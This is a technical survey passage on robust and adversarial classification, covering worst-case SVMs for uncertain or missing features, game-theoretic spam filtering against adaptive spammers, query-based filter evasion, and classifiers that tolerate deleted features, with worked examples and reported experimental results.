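Sometimes the errors of individual measurements have known limits. El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis treated this case in a 2003 technical report, *Robust Classification with Interval Data*. Suppose feature j of example i lies within rᵢⱼ of its recorded value. The true example is then somewhere in a box. The earlier formula for a limit on each coordinate carries over, with a separate limit for each feature, and the smallest possible margin is

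yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − Σⱼ rᵢⱼ|wⱼ|.

The earlier classifier, with w = (3, 4), gives the point (1, 1) a margin of 7. If the first feature is accurate to within 0.1 and the second only to within 1, the worst-case margin is 7 − 0.3 − 4 = 2.7. Almost all of the reduction comes from the weight on the less accurate feature. Minimizing the worst-case hinge loss with separate error limits therefore favors reliance on more accurate features, which a common limit for all features would not do.

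The formula also saves a great deal of computation. A linear classifier that labels every corner of a box correctly also labels every point inside it correctly, but a box with 20 features has more than a million corners. The formula replaces the constraints for all those corners with one constraint per example.

Trafalis and Gilbert (2006), in *Robust classification and regression using support vector machines*, studied the training of support vector machines on inputs with bounded perturbations. If example i can move by a Euclidean distance of up to rᵢ, the usual SVM constraint becomes

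yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − rᵢ‖w‖ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ,

where ξᵢ ≥ 0 is the slack, the amount by which the example may fall short of a margin of 1. The smallest slack that satisfies the constraint is the worst-case hinge loss. A Euclidean limit leads to a second-order cone program. Limits on each coordinate, or on the sum of the absolute changes, lead to linear constraints.

### From a chance constraint to an ellipsoid

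Hard limits do not suit every kind of error. A normally distributed error has no upper limit, so no classifier can guard against all its values. In 2004 Bhattacharyya, Pannagadatta and Smola, in *A Second order Cone Programming Formulation for Classifying Missing Data*, replaced the SVM constraint with a chance constraint, a requirement that must hold with at least a stated probability:

Pr(yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ) ≥ p.

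Here xᵢ is a random vector with mean x̄ᵢ and covariance matrix Σᵢ, which describe the uncertainty about one example. (In the minimax probability machine, they describe a whole class.) The margin then has mean yᵢ(w·x̄ᵢ + b) and standard deviation √(wᵀΣᵢw). If xᵢ is normal, the margin is too, and the chance constraint holds exactly when

yᵢ(w·x̄ᵢ + b) − k√(wᵀΣᵢw) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ,

where k is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p.

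Shivaswamy, Bhattacharyya and Smola (2006), in *Second Order Cone Programming Approaches for Handling Missing and Uncertain Data*, extended this to any distribution with the given mean and covariance. The bound behind the minimax probability machine requires 1/(1 + k²) ≤ 1 − p, so k = √(p/(1 − p)). The constraint has the same form as before, but with a larger k:

| Required probability p | k for a normal distribution | k for any distribution |
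| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 3 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 4.36 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 9.95 |

The same constraint follows without probabilities if the uncertainty set for x is the ellipsoid of points x̄ᵢ + Σᵢ^(1/2)v, where v has length at most k and Σᵢ^(1/2) is the matrix square root of Σᵢ. The score changes by w·Σᵢ^(1/2)v, or equivalently (Σᵢ^(1/2)w)·v. By the earlier result for Euclidean limits, this lowers the margin by at most k‖Σᵢ^(1/2)w‖ = k√(wᵀΣᵢw). Requiring a sufficient margin with probability p is therefore equivalent to requiring it everywhere in an ellipsoid whose size depends on p.

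In the earlier example, the point (1, 1) has margin 7. If the first feature is exact and the second has a standard deviation of 0.5, a weight of 4 on the second feature gives the margin a standard deviation of 2. For p = 90%, the left side of the constraint is 7 − 2.56 = 4.44 under the normal assumption and 7 − 6 = 1 without it. For p = 95%, the left side is 3.72 under the normal assumption. Without that assumption it is −1.72, so the point needs a slack of 2.72. A constraint with a slack above 1 no longer guarantees a correct label with probability p, because it allows negative margins.

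When p is below 50%, k is negative in the normal version. The learner then judges each example by the most favorable point in its ellipsoid, and the problem is no longer convex. Shivaswamy and colleagues say this is the problem Bi and Zhang studied in 2004 using a procedure that finds only a local optimum.

### Missing values

Both papers apply the method to records with missing features. The standard remedy, imputation, estimates the missing values and then treats the estimates as observations. The robust classifier also uses the uncertainty of the estimates.

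Bhattacharyya and colleagues model each class as a normal distribution and estimate its mean and covariance with the expectation-maximization algorithm. Starting from a first guess, the algorithm fills in the missing values, re-estimates the mean and covariance from the completed data, and repeats these two steps. The final covariance matrix gives a best estimate for each missing value and the variance around it.

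Suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and a record contains only the first, with a value of 2. The best estimate of the second is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, with a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, or a standard deviation of 0.6. Imputation uses only the estimate of 1.6. With p = 90%, the robust classifier requires a sufficient margin for all values between about 0.8 and 2.4 under the normal assumption, or between −0.2 and 3.4 without it. The ellipsoid is a line segment here because the first feature is known exactly.

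The class of a test record is unknown, and so are the right mean and covariance for filling it in. The procedure therefore fills in the record once for each class, measures how many standard deviations each version lies from the classifier's boundary, and uses the label of the version that lies farther away.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared this method with an SVM trained on imputed data, using the Pima diabetes, heart disease and ionosphere data sets. They deleted half the features from either 50% or 90% of the records and averaged over ten random versions of each data set. Their main measure was the worst-case error, which counts a test record as wrong unless its whole ellipsoid lies on the correct side of the boundary. This measure favors a method trained to keep ellipsoids on one side. The robust classifier was only marginally better when half the records had missing values, but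 the gain was significant at 90%. The paper gives the error rates only in plots. For the ordinary error rate, it reports only that the robust classifier did not get worse as p increased.

The 2006 experiments provide better evidence, because Shivaswamy and colleagues also compared ordinary error rates. They trained classifiers to tell images of the digit 3 from images of the digit 8, after deleting 75% of the pixels from half the training images and from every test image. The robust classifier had lower ordinary and worst-case error than the SVM with imputation. On the heart, ionosphere and sonar data, with half the features missing from each test record, its error was nearly as low as that of an SVM trained and tested on complete data, provided k had a suitable value. These results, too, appear only in plots.

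### How large to make the set

A weakness of the chance-constrained SVM is that the user has to set the size of the ellipsoids, through p or k, while the data determine only their shape. The minimax probability machine instead finds the largest k for which the classes can still be separated. Shivaswamy and colleagues used the same k for all incomplete records and plotted the test error for a range of values, but gave no rule for choosing one in advance. On the heart, ionosphere and sonar data, they went up to k = 1.4, which corresponds to a probability of 92% if the errors are normal, but only 66% if they can have any distribution. The gains therefore came from ellipsoids much smaller than a distribution-free guarantee of 90% or more would require.

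Kernels make the covariance harder to choose, because the uncertainty is then in a list of kernel values, and expectation-maximization doesn't provide a covariance for these. Shivaswamy and colleagues suggest either assuming equal uncertainty in all directions or estimating the covariance from each example's nearest neighbors.

They also warn that drawing an ellipsoid around an irregular set of possible inputs would typically make the classifier "overly pessimistic". They instead draw random points from the actual set and require a sufficient margin only at those points, a problem an ordinary SVM solver can handle. A theorem by Calafiore and Campi gives the number of points needed to satisfy nearly all of the original constraints with high probability, and this number grows with the number of weights. With ten weights, it takes more than 1,400 points to be 99% sure that the constraint fails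 on at most 5% of the set, and each uncertain example requires its own sample.

Xu and colleagues object that the earlier robust classifiers produce overly conservative solutions even when every ellipsoid has the right size. These classifiers give each example its own uncertainty set and allow the worst error in all of them at once. If 20 measurements have independent errors that are equally likely to help or harm, the chance that all 20 do harm is about one in a million. A systematic error, such as one from a badly calibrated instrument, does not produce this worst case either, because it shifts all examples in the same direction, while the most harmful shifts for classes +1 and −1 are in opposite directions. Xu and colleagues instead limit the total disturbance across all examples, which led them to an exact link with regularization. Their objection is weaker when an opponent chooses the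 changes, since a spammer can rewrite every message in the most harmful way.

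## The first game between a spam filter and a spammer, 2004 and 2005

A spammer can rewrite every message, but each change has a cost. An uncertainty set cannot represent this, because it allows some changes at no cost and rules out the rest. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues at the University of Washington assigned a cost to each change and modeled spam filtering as a game between the filter and the spammer, each with its own gains and costs. They knew of no earlier systematic approach to adversaries who adapt to a classifier.

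### What each player gains and pays

For each message, the learner receives a utility that depends on the predicted and true classes, positive for a correct prediction and negative for an error. It also incurs a cost Vᵢ for every feature i it measures. The adversary receives more utility if a spam message gets through than if the filter blocks it. Changing message x into x′ incurs a transformation cost W(x, x′), the sum of the costs of the individual feature changes. Each player maximizes its average utility minus its costs.

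The game is not zero-sum, because the learner gains nothing from the spammer's spending on disguising spam, and a blocked legitimate message hurts the learner without helping the spammer.

Measurement costs matter in fields such as counterterrorism, where collecting one more fact can require a large staff and invade people's privacy. The spam experiments did not test this part of the model because checking an email for a word takes almost no effort.

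The learner first trains an ordinary naive Bayes filter on untampered mail. The spammer knows this filter exactly, assumes that the learner expects no tampering, and works out the best disguise for each message. The learner, who knows the spammer's gains and costs, then replaces the original filter with the one that best counters these disguises.

### The cheapest disguise

Because naive Bayes treats words as independent within each class, their evidence adds up. The log-odds of spam, meaning the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of spam and legitimate mail, are

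log [P(spam)/P(legitimate)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | spam)/P(xᵢ | legitimate)].

The filter blocks a message if its log-odds of being spam exceed a threshold, which depends on the learner's utilities. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1, a missed spam message −1 and a blocked legitimate message −10. Blocking is better only if the message is more than (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5 times as likely to be spam as legitimate, so the threshold is log 5.5, or about 1.7.

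To get a blocked message through, the spammer must lower its log-odds by at least the gap, the amount by which they exceed the threshold. If change j costs cⱼ and lowers the log-odds by gⱼ, the cheapest disguise solves

minimize Σⱼ cⱼδⱼ subject to Σⱼ gⱼδⱼ ≥ gap,

where δⱼ is 1 if the spammer makes change j and 0 otherwise, with at most one change per feature. This is an integer program, an optimization problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers.

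Suppose an email's log-odds of being spam are 1.5 over the filter's threshold. The spammer can insert two words, which cost 1 each and lower the log-odds by 0.9 and 0.7, or delete a word, which costs 3 and lowers them by 1.6. Neither insertion is enough alone, but together they lower the log-odds by as much as the deletion, at a cost of 2. The spammer therefore makes both insertions if getting the message through is worth more than 2. If it is worth only 1.5, the spammer sends the email unchanged and the filter blocks it. If the email were 1.7 over the threshold, the lowest-cost disguise would be the deletion plus one insertion, at a cost of 4.

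Starting with the change that achieves the most per unit of cost does not always give the lowest-cost disguise. If the deletion cost 1.9, a spammer following this rule would make the insertion worth 0.9 and then the deletion, for a total cost of 2.9, although the deletion alone would be enough. Finding the lowest-cost disguise is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

Dalvi and colleagues therefore round the log-odds to whole units and use dynamic programming, which builds the solution from solutions to smaller problems. If each feature has only one possible change, let F(i, w) be the lowest cost of reducing the log-odds by w using only the first i changes. The spammer either skips change i or makes it, so

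F(i, w) = min[F(i − 1, w), cᵢ + F(i − 1, w − gᵢ)].

F is zero when w is zero or negative, and infinite when w is positive and no changes remain. In units of 0.1, the example has a gap of 15 and reductions of 9, 7 and 16. The first insertion alone cannot close a gap of 15, so F(1, 15) is infinite. The second insertion reduces the gap to 8, which the first can close at a cost of 1, so F(2, 15) = 1 + F(1, 8) = 2. Using the deletion would cost 3, so F(3, 15) is also 2. The running time is at most proportional to the gap in these units, so rounding ten times more finely can take ten times as long.

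The program can skip some messages altogether. If the best change lowers the log-odds by 0.9 per unit of cost and success is worth 20, the spammer can lower the log-odds by at most 18 before the cost exceeds the benefit. The spammer gives up on any message that needs a larger reduction.

### The filter's best reply

Disguises change only one quantity in the filter's calculation, the probability that a spam message arrives in the form x′. The learner replaces P(x′ | spam) with

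Σ P(x | spam), summed over every original x that the spammer would send as x′.

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would send it unchanged, either because the ordinary filter lets it through or because disguising it would cost too much.

In the example, the disguised email scores 0.1 below the threshold of log 5.5, so the odds that it is spam are about 5 to 1. If each of the two inserted words occurs in 5% of untampered spam, spam with neither word is (0.95/0.05)² = 361 times as common as otherwise identical spam with both. The two versions with only one of the words are each 19 times as common. The spammer would add the missing words to all three versions. Including the spam that already had both words, there would then be 361 + 19 + 19 + 1 = 400 times as much spam with both words as before. This raises the odds to about 2,000 to 1, so the new filter blocks the email.

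A long message has too many possible originals to list. Dalvi and colleagues prove that if x′ is the lowest-cost disguise of some original, it is also the lowest-cost disguise of any version in which the spammer has already made some of the changes. The proof assumes that changing a feature directly never costs more than changing it in two steps. The program can therefore start with originals that differ from x′ by one change, which gives a lower bound on the sum. In the example, these originals and x′ itself give 19 + 19 + 1 = 39 times as much spam as before, or odds of 195 to 1, which is already enough to block the email. The lower bound worked well in their experiments.

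The ordinary filter blocked the original email at odds of about 25 to 1, but under the formula the new filter lets it through. Because a disguise costs only 2, the model assumes that the spammer never sends the email undisguised, so its probability under spam becomes zero. Dalvi and colleagues give this as the reason why the new filter blocked fewer legitimate messages that look like spam. However, a spammer who doesn't bother with disguises would also reach the inbox.

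### Why they gave up on general equilibria

The new filter is not part of a Nash equilibrium, because the spammer would gain by going back to the original email. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio criticize the 2004 solution in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) because it lets each player adapt only once.

Dalvi and colleagues considered looking for equilibria but found that there were too many strategies. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ possible messages, and a classifier can label each one either way, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible classifiers. Five features allow more than four billion classifiers, and ten allow more than 10³⁰⁰. The best algorithms they knew for finding Nash equilibria in games that are not zero-sum could take time exponential in the number of strategies.

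They also doubted that an equilibrium would be useful, since it assumes an opponent who plays optimally. They considered that assumption "highly unrealistic" here, and argued that standard game theory offers no guidance against opponents who play differently.

The paper states that a Nash equilibrium always exists in one special case, where changing one message into another either costs one unit or is impossible. An algorithm can then find the equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of possible messages, though the paper omits the proof for lack of space. Even in this case, the players must know the probability of every message, and each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of messages. Later researchers made equilibria easier to compute by restricting the game, for instance to classifiers defined by a list of weights.

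### Experiments on two email collections

Dalvi and colleagues tested their filter on Ling-Spam, which contains 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages, and on a second collection with 642 legitimate and 789 spam messages. A delivered spam message was worth 20 to the spammer. They compared three kinds of disguise:

- Adding words cost 1 per word, so the spammer could add up to 20.
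- In a version that charged by length, each added character cost 0.1, which allowed 200 characters.
- Replacing a word with a synonym from the WordNet database cost 1.

The learner had the same utilities as in the example above, with a penalty of 10, 100 or 1,000 for blocking a legitimate message. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages in Ling-Spam each filter missed under the lowest and highest penalties. The "aware" filter is the learner's best response to the spammer's disguises.

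| Disguise | Ordinary filter, penalty 10 | Aware filter, penalty 10 | Ordinary filter, penalty 1,000 | Aware filter, penalty 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94 | not reported | 165 | not reported |
| Added words | 481 | 93 | 481 | 164 |
| Added characters | 477 | 94 | 477 | 165 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 | 414 | 229 |

When spammers could add up to 20 words, all the spam got past the ordinary filter. At a penalty of 10, this filter's average utility was 0.66, slightly worse than the 0.67 for delivering all mail, because it still blocked two legitimate messages. The aware filter missed about as much spam as the ordinary filter had missed when the spam was undisguised. Spam disguised with synonyms was harder to counter. The aware filter blocked only one legitimate message, in the synonym test with a penalty of 10.

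These results are for a spammer whose behavior, gains and costs are exactly what the learner expects. Dalvi and colleagues did not test the filter against a spammer with different costs, or one who sends messages undisguised. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues later built a filter that treats the spammer's gains and beliefs as uncertain (*Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*). In their test on Ling-Spam, adding at most two words got all the spam past an ordinary naive Bayes filter, while their own filter missed about 6%.

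Dalvi and colleagues also simulated repeated play on the Ling-Spam corpus, with the spammer adding words to disguise spam. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the latest filter's decisions and chose disguises against that model, and the learner then updated its filter. The adversary-aware filter did much better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but the learner's utility alternated between two values and play never settled into an equilibrium. Once the spammer inserted words typical of legitimate mail, they became common in spam and no longer worked as a disguise. The spammer then dropped them, which made them typical of legitimate mail again.

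### How many test messages an attacker needs

Dalvi and colleagues acknowledged that the players would probably not know each other's parameters in practice, but thought each could guess them roughly. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that the adversary knows the classifier perfectly. They asked how much an attacker can find out by experiment, for example by opening an email account behind the filter and checking which test messages arrive.

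In their model, the attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. The attacker knows which features the filter might use, but not their weights. In a membership query, the attacker submits any message and learns only its predicted class. A cost function a(x) measures how much worse message x is for the attacker than the ideal spam message. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest a(x) among all messages that the filter lets through.

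A set of classifiers is "ACRE learnable" (for adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if some algorithm always finds a message with this minimal cost using a limited number of queries. That number must be at most polynomial in the number of features and the lengths of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting messages. If the algorithm only guarantees a cost within a factor k of the minimum, the set is ACRE k-learnable. The attacker only needs to find one low-cost message that gets through and does not need to reconstruct the whole classifier.

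Some classifiers are not learnable in this sense. If a filter lets through only two messages and the attacker starts with the higher-cost one, finding the other can take an exponential number of queries. But linear classifiers, which include naive Bayes filters, are vulnerable. If the features are continuous and the cost is a weighted sum of the changes, an attacker can get arbitrarily close to the minimal cost with polynomially many queries. The lowest-cost attack then changes only the feature with the largest weight relative to its cost, and the attacker uses the queries to estimate the weights.

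For yes-or-no features where every change counts equally, Lowd and Meek's algorithm is guaranteed to find a message that passes the filter with at most twice the minimum number of differences from the ideal spam message. It starts from a message that passes and lists its differences from the ideal. It undoes any difference that isn't needed to pass, replaces two differences with a single new one wherever the message still passes, and stops when neither step is possible. If the message still had more than twice the minimum number of differences, its two least helpful differences would together help it pass less than the most helpful difference in the best solution does, so the algorithm could still make a replacement.

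### Attacks on filters trained with Hotmail messages

Lowd and Meek tested the algorithm on a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy (logistic regression) filter, both linear, which they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages with about 290,000 features. The simulated attacker used only English words, from either a dictionary list of 23,000 or a random selection of 1,000.

| Filter and word list | Median number of changes | Median number of queries |
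| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes, 23,000 words | 23 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes, 1,000 words | 31 | 23,000 |
| Maximum entropy, 23,000 words | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy, 1,000 words | 12 | 9,000 |

No disguise needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of word changes, well within the guaranteed factor of two. These figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the algorithm failed at the start because it found no word that changed the filter's decision. Sending thousands of test emails per disguise is also a lot of work, but Lowd and Meek had designed the algorithm to be easy to analyze and expected that knowledge of spam could greatly reduce the number. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, recent attacks on machine learning models typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, but reducing the number remains the main challenge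 for attackers without inside knowledge.

A spammer can reuse the results of the queries across many messages by looking for words that disguise spam in general. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek found that 30 such words got half of the blocked spam past either filter. Without queries, a spammer needed up to 150 words, chosen because they were common in sources such as news articles or online discussions but rare in spam. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers were already using them. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) mentions a 2004 demonstration of the same effect. Before any attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but the query attack needed fewer changes to defeat it because it gave more words large negative weights.

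Later work extended the theory beyond linear classifiers. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues studied classifiers for which either the blocked or the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. They showed that an attacker needs only polynomially many queries to find a disguise that changes the input almost as little as possible, even when reconstructing the boundary would take exponentially many. Vorobeychik and Li proved in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (2014) that if a learner can efficiently learn a type of classifier, an attacker can efficiently learn a close copy from its decisions. The copy is accurate on typical messages, but the theorem does not guarantee accuracy on unusual ones that an attacker might construct.

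In Lowd and Meek's model, the filter stays fixed while the attacker queries it, whereas in the 2004 game the learner responds to the attack. Their preliminary tests suggested that frequent retraining helps against inserted words, especially if the filter gives recent messages more weight. They left open whether what a spammer learns about the current filter helps against later versions.

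## Classifiers that survive deleted or corrupted features, 2006 to 2010

Dalvi and colleagues needed the cost of every possible disguise to find the best response to a spammer. A simpler model instead limits how much the adversary can change, such as by letting it delete at most K features from each input. Globerson and Roweis (2006) proposed this model in *Nightmare at Test Time* to cover both accidents and opponents. A few pixels of a camera may fail, for example, or a word that marked spam in the training mail, such as "hurricane", may disappear from later spam. In both cases, a feature that was informative during training is zero at test time, and a classifier that gave it a large weight does badly.

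Globerson and Roweis designed their method, FDROP, to guard against the worst deletion of features, so it needs no model of how deletions happen. They had considered assuming that features disappear at random, but that model might be wrong.

### The most damaging deletion

In a linear classifier, feature j contributes ywⱼxⱼ to the margin of an example. Deleting the feature sets xⱼ to zero and removes this contribution. An adversary that knows the weights therefore deletes the K features with the largest contributions. If these add up to s and the original margin is m, the worst-case hinge loss is

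max(0, 1 − m + s).

Suppose three features contribute 2.0, 0.6 and 0.4 to a margin of 3. If the adversary can delete one feature (K = 1), it deletes the first, and the margin falls to 1. If it can delete two (K = 2), the margin falls to 0.4, which gives a hinge loss of 0.6. If the contributions are 1, 1 and 1, the margin is also 3, but one deletion leaves 2 and two deletions leave 1, so the loss stays at zero. The ordinary hinge loss is zero for both sets of contributions, so it does not favor the even spread.

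With a bounded change of size r, the loss of margin was r·D(w) for every example. With deletion, the loss depends on the example, because the adversary can delete a word only from messages that contain it. The adversary also cannot insert words, although insertion was the most effective disguise in the experiments of Dalvi and colleagues.

FDROP minimizes

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − mᵢ + sᵢ),

where C sets how much the training loss counts relative to the regularizer.

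### From a min-max problem to a single minimization

For fixed weights, sorting the contributions gives sᵢ, as with the rescaled word counts of Teo and colleagues. But the most damaging set changes as the weights change during training, and there are too many possible sets to write one constraint for each. Globerson and Roweis avoid listing them all in two steps.

They first let the adversary delete fractions of features. If cⱼ is the contribution of feature j and aⱼ is the deleted fraction, then

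s = max Σⱼ aⱼcⱼ subject to 0 ≤ aⱼ ≤ 1 and Σⱼ aⱼ = K.

Allowing fractional deletions does not help the adversary, because moving part of a deletion from a smaller contribution to a larger one never reduces the total removed. In the first example with K = 1, deleting half of each of the two largest contributions removes 1.3, while deleting all of the largest removes 2.0. The maximum is therefore the same as before, but the problem is now a linear program.

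The second step uses duality. Every linear program that maximizes something has a dual, a minimization problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual is

minimize Kz + Σⱼ vⱼ subject to z + vⱼ ≥ cⱼ and vⱼ ≥ 0.

The variable z is a threshold shared by all features, and vⱼ is a nonnegative amount added to it for feature j. The constraints require z + vⱼ to be at least as large as feature j's contribution, so no K contributions can add up to more than Kz + Σⱼ vⱼ. This bound is exact if z is the K-th largest contribution and each vⱼ covers only the excess over z. For example, if the contributions are 2.0, 0.6 and 0.4 and K = 2, then z = 0.6, v₁ = 1.4 and the other vⱼ are zero. The bound is 2 × 0.6 + 1.4 = 2.6, which is the sum of the two largest contributions.

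Because the inner problem is now also a minimization, the learner can choose the weights, prices and surcharges together:

minimize ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − mᵢ + tᵢ)

subject to tᵢ ≥ Kzᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ, zᵢ + vᵢⱼ ≥ yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ and vᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

Once slack variables replace the hinge, this is a quadratic program, with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Standard solvers find its global minimum in polynomial time. But with n examples and d features, it has on the order of n × d variables, compared with n + d for a support vector machine. For 100 images of 784 pixels, it has more than 78,000 variables instead of 884. Globerson and Roweis considered the program feasible for roughly a thousand examples with a thousand features.

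FDROP also loses the SVM's ability to use kernels. An SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of training examples, so the algorithm uses only their dot products, which a kernel can supply. In FDROP, the examples in that sum have some features wholly or partly deleted, which changes the kernel values.

### Deleting the same features from every example

FDROP lets the adversary delete different pixels from each image. This covers a dead camera pixel, which is missing from every image, because the adversary could delete the same pixel each time. But it is more pessimistic than necessary for that case.

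Globerson and Roweis considered a version in which the same K deletions apply to all examples. The outer problem remains convex, as it does for the transformations of Teo and colleagues, but the worst set is difficult to find. When each example has its own deletions, the adversary only has to make each sum sᵢ as large as possible. With a shared set, it has to weigh the losses of different examples against each other, and these losses do not add up feature by feature. For instance, if two words each contribute 1.5 to a message's margin of 3, deleting either one leaves the loss at zero, but deleting both raises it to 1. The damage from deleting a word thus depends on which other words the adversary deletes, so sorting no longer finds the worst set.

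Relaxing to fractions does not help either, because the adversary would then be maximizing a convex function, which has no known efficient solution in general. A program can try every possible set if there are few of them, but the experiments often used a K of around ten, which usually gives too many sets to try.

### Tests with random deletions

Globerson and Roweis compared FDROP with a linear SVM on handwritten digits and spam. They trained on complete data and then deleted features from the test data at random, so the experiments measured whether preparing for worst-case deletions helps against random ones.

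For the digits, they used twelve pairs from MNIST, such as 4 and 9, on which an SVM had an error above 5%. They trained on 50 images per digit, tested on 300 images, and repeated this with 20 random subsets. As they deleted more pixels from each test image, up to 150, FDROP's error rose less than the SVM's. They chose K separately for each pair and each number of deletions, using 200 other images with the same number of deleted pixels, which a learner could not do without knowing how many features will fail.

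The best K was smaller than the number of deleted pixels. For the digits 4 and 7 with 50 random deletions, for example, the error fell until K reached 25. Random deletions often hit unimportant pixels, so fewer well-chosen deletions do as much damage. In pictures of the adversary's choices, 50 deletions made a 5 look like a 3 and a 9 look like a 7.

In the spam experiments, Globerson and Roweis trained on only 50 emails from each of two collections. The public SpamBase collection has 4,601 emails with 57 features, and the private one had 5,000 emails with 185 features from one of the researchers' mailboxes. On SpamBase, FDROP beat the SVM even with no features deleted, which they attribute either to changes in the data over time or to overfitting by the SVM. On the private collection, FDROP was better with up to 20 features deleted. Beyond that, both methods had the same error as a filter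 that labels every email legitimate. As in much of the earlier work, the error rates appear only in plots.

### A faster solver and a larger spam test

Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis later applied FDROP to far more data in a chapter of *Dataset Shift* (Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008). They presented deletion as a form of covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes after training but the probability of each label given the input does not. They also explicitly formulated the game as zero-sum, with the regularized worst-case loss as the adversary's payoff.

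Their solver avoids constructing the large quadratic program by working in rounds. Each round sorts the contributions to find the worst deletions under the current weights, then computes the total loss and its slope at those weights. Because the loss is convex, its tangent at this point never rises above it. The solver adds this tangent to those from earlier rounds and finds the weights that minimize the regularizer plus the highest of the tangents. The computation per round grows in proportion to n × d, and a few hundred rounds were enough in practice. A standard interior-point solver needs memory proportional to the square of n × d.

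The chapter uses the same competition emails as Teo and colleagues. The training emails came from one inbox and the test emails from three others. The vocabulary had 206,908 words, so the full quadratic program could have had more than 800 million variables. With K = 14, accuracy rose from 77.20% for the SVM to 86.63%, and the area under the ROC curve from 90.02% to 94.03%. Teo and colleagues reported lower accuracies because they prepared the emails differently. Nobody had deleted words from the test emails, so the gain came from protection against ordinary differences between inboxes. Later researchers used FDROP as a baseline in email experiments.

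According to the chapter, the adversary may be too strong. Spammers may not know the filter's weights, and an ordinary SVM may do better if no features disappear or the training set is large. The proposed remedy is to choose K on separate data and to allow K = 0, which makes FDROP an ordinary SVM.

### Features of unequal value

FDROP counts every deleted feature equally. Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, instead gave each feature j a value vⱼ and let the adversary delete any set of features whose total value is at most N. In medical diagnosis, for instance, the value could reflect the price of a test. The hospital may run every test on the patients in the training data, but later patients' insurance may not cover all the tests.

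Let P be the total value of all features minus N, the least value that can survive. If J is a set of surviving features and V(J) is its total value, the learner solves

minimize (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to yᵢ(b + Σⱼ∈J wⱼxᵢⱼ) ≥ V(J)/P − ξᵢ for every allowed J,

with ξᵢ ≥ 0 and |wⱼ| ≤ B for every weight. The required margin increases with the value of the surviving features. With ten features of value 1 and N = 2, it is 1 after two deletions and 1.25 when nothing is missing.

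The objective and constraints are linear, but there is a constraint for every allowed set. Dekel and Shamir use the same combination of fractional deletions and duality to obtain a linear program with on the order of n × d variables and constraints. It is exact if every value is 0 or 1 and N is a whole number. With other values, finding the worst set resembles the spammer's problem of finding the lowest-cost disguise, and fractional deletions can help the adversary. However, an optimal fractional solution splits at most one feature, which keeps the error small. The extended version, *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features* (Dekel, Shamir and Xiao, 2009), proves that the optimal objective value increases by at most B if the examples have length at most 1.

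### Why a limit on the largest weight spreads the risk

The limit |wⱼ| ≤ B replaces the SVM's penalty on the squared length of w. A class +1 example with two features, with values 2 and 1, illustrates the effect. Suppose the learner wants a margin of 1 with the smallest possible weights, and the adversary then deletes the first feature.

| Size of the weights | Weights | Contributions | Margin after deletion |
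| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of absolute weights | 0.5, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Euclidean length | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Largest absolute weight | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.33 |

Making the sum small produces a sparse classifier, which here ignores the second feature. Making the largest weight small instead produces a dense classifier, which uses as many features as possible, because once the first weight is at the limit, raising the second to the same limit doesn't increase the largest weight. If all feature values lie between −1 and 1, each deletion can then reduce the margin by at most B.

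A classifier can survive deleted features only if the features are redundant, so that those remaining still identify the class. Dekel and Shamir demonstrated this with 1,000 artificial examples that had 20 ordinary features and two copies of the correct label. They also flipped the labels at random with a probability of 20%. After they deleted both copies from the test data, the SVM's error was 47.7%, close to guessing, while their linear program's error was 22%, just above the best possible. But they had given the two copies a value of 10 each and all other features a value of 1, so the program's input already indicated which features were less reliable.

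### Guarantees for altered test data

Ordinary error bounds assume that test data resemble training data. Dekel and colleagues could still prove one, because the worst-case training loss already includes the adversary's changes. They assume that the original examples come from one distribution, that feature values lie between −1 and 1, and that b = 0. Suppose every training example keeps a margin of at least κV(J)/P under every allowed deletion. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new examples under the worst deletions is at most 1 − exp(−β/(n − 1)), where

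β = ln(n/δ) + Σⱼ ln max(1, 4PB/(κvⱼ)).

The sum has one term per feature, so the bound weakens as the number of features grows. Suppose the classifier makes no training errors, B = κ = 1, δ = 5% and every feature has a value of 1. The bound is then about 7.5% with 4,000 emails, 57 features and 10 deletions, and about 41% with 12,000 images, 784 pixels and 50 deletions.

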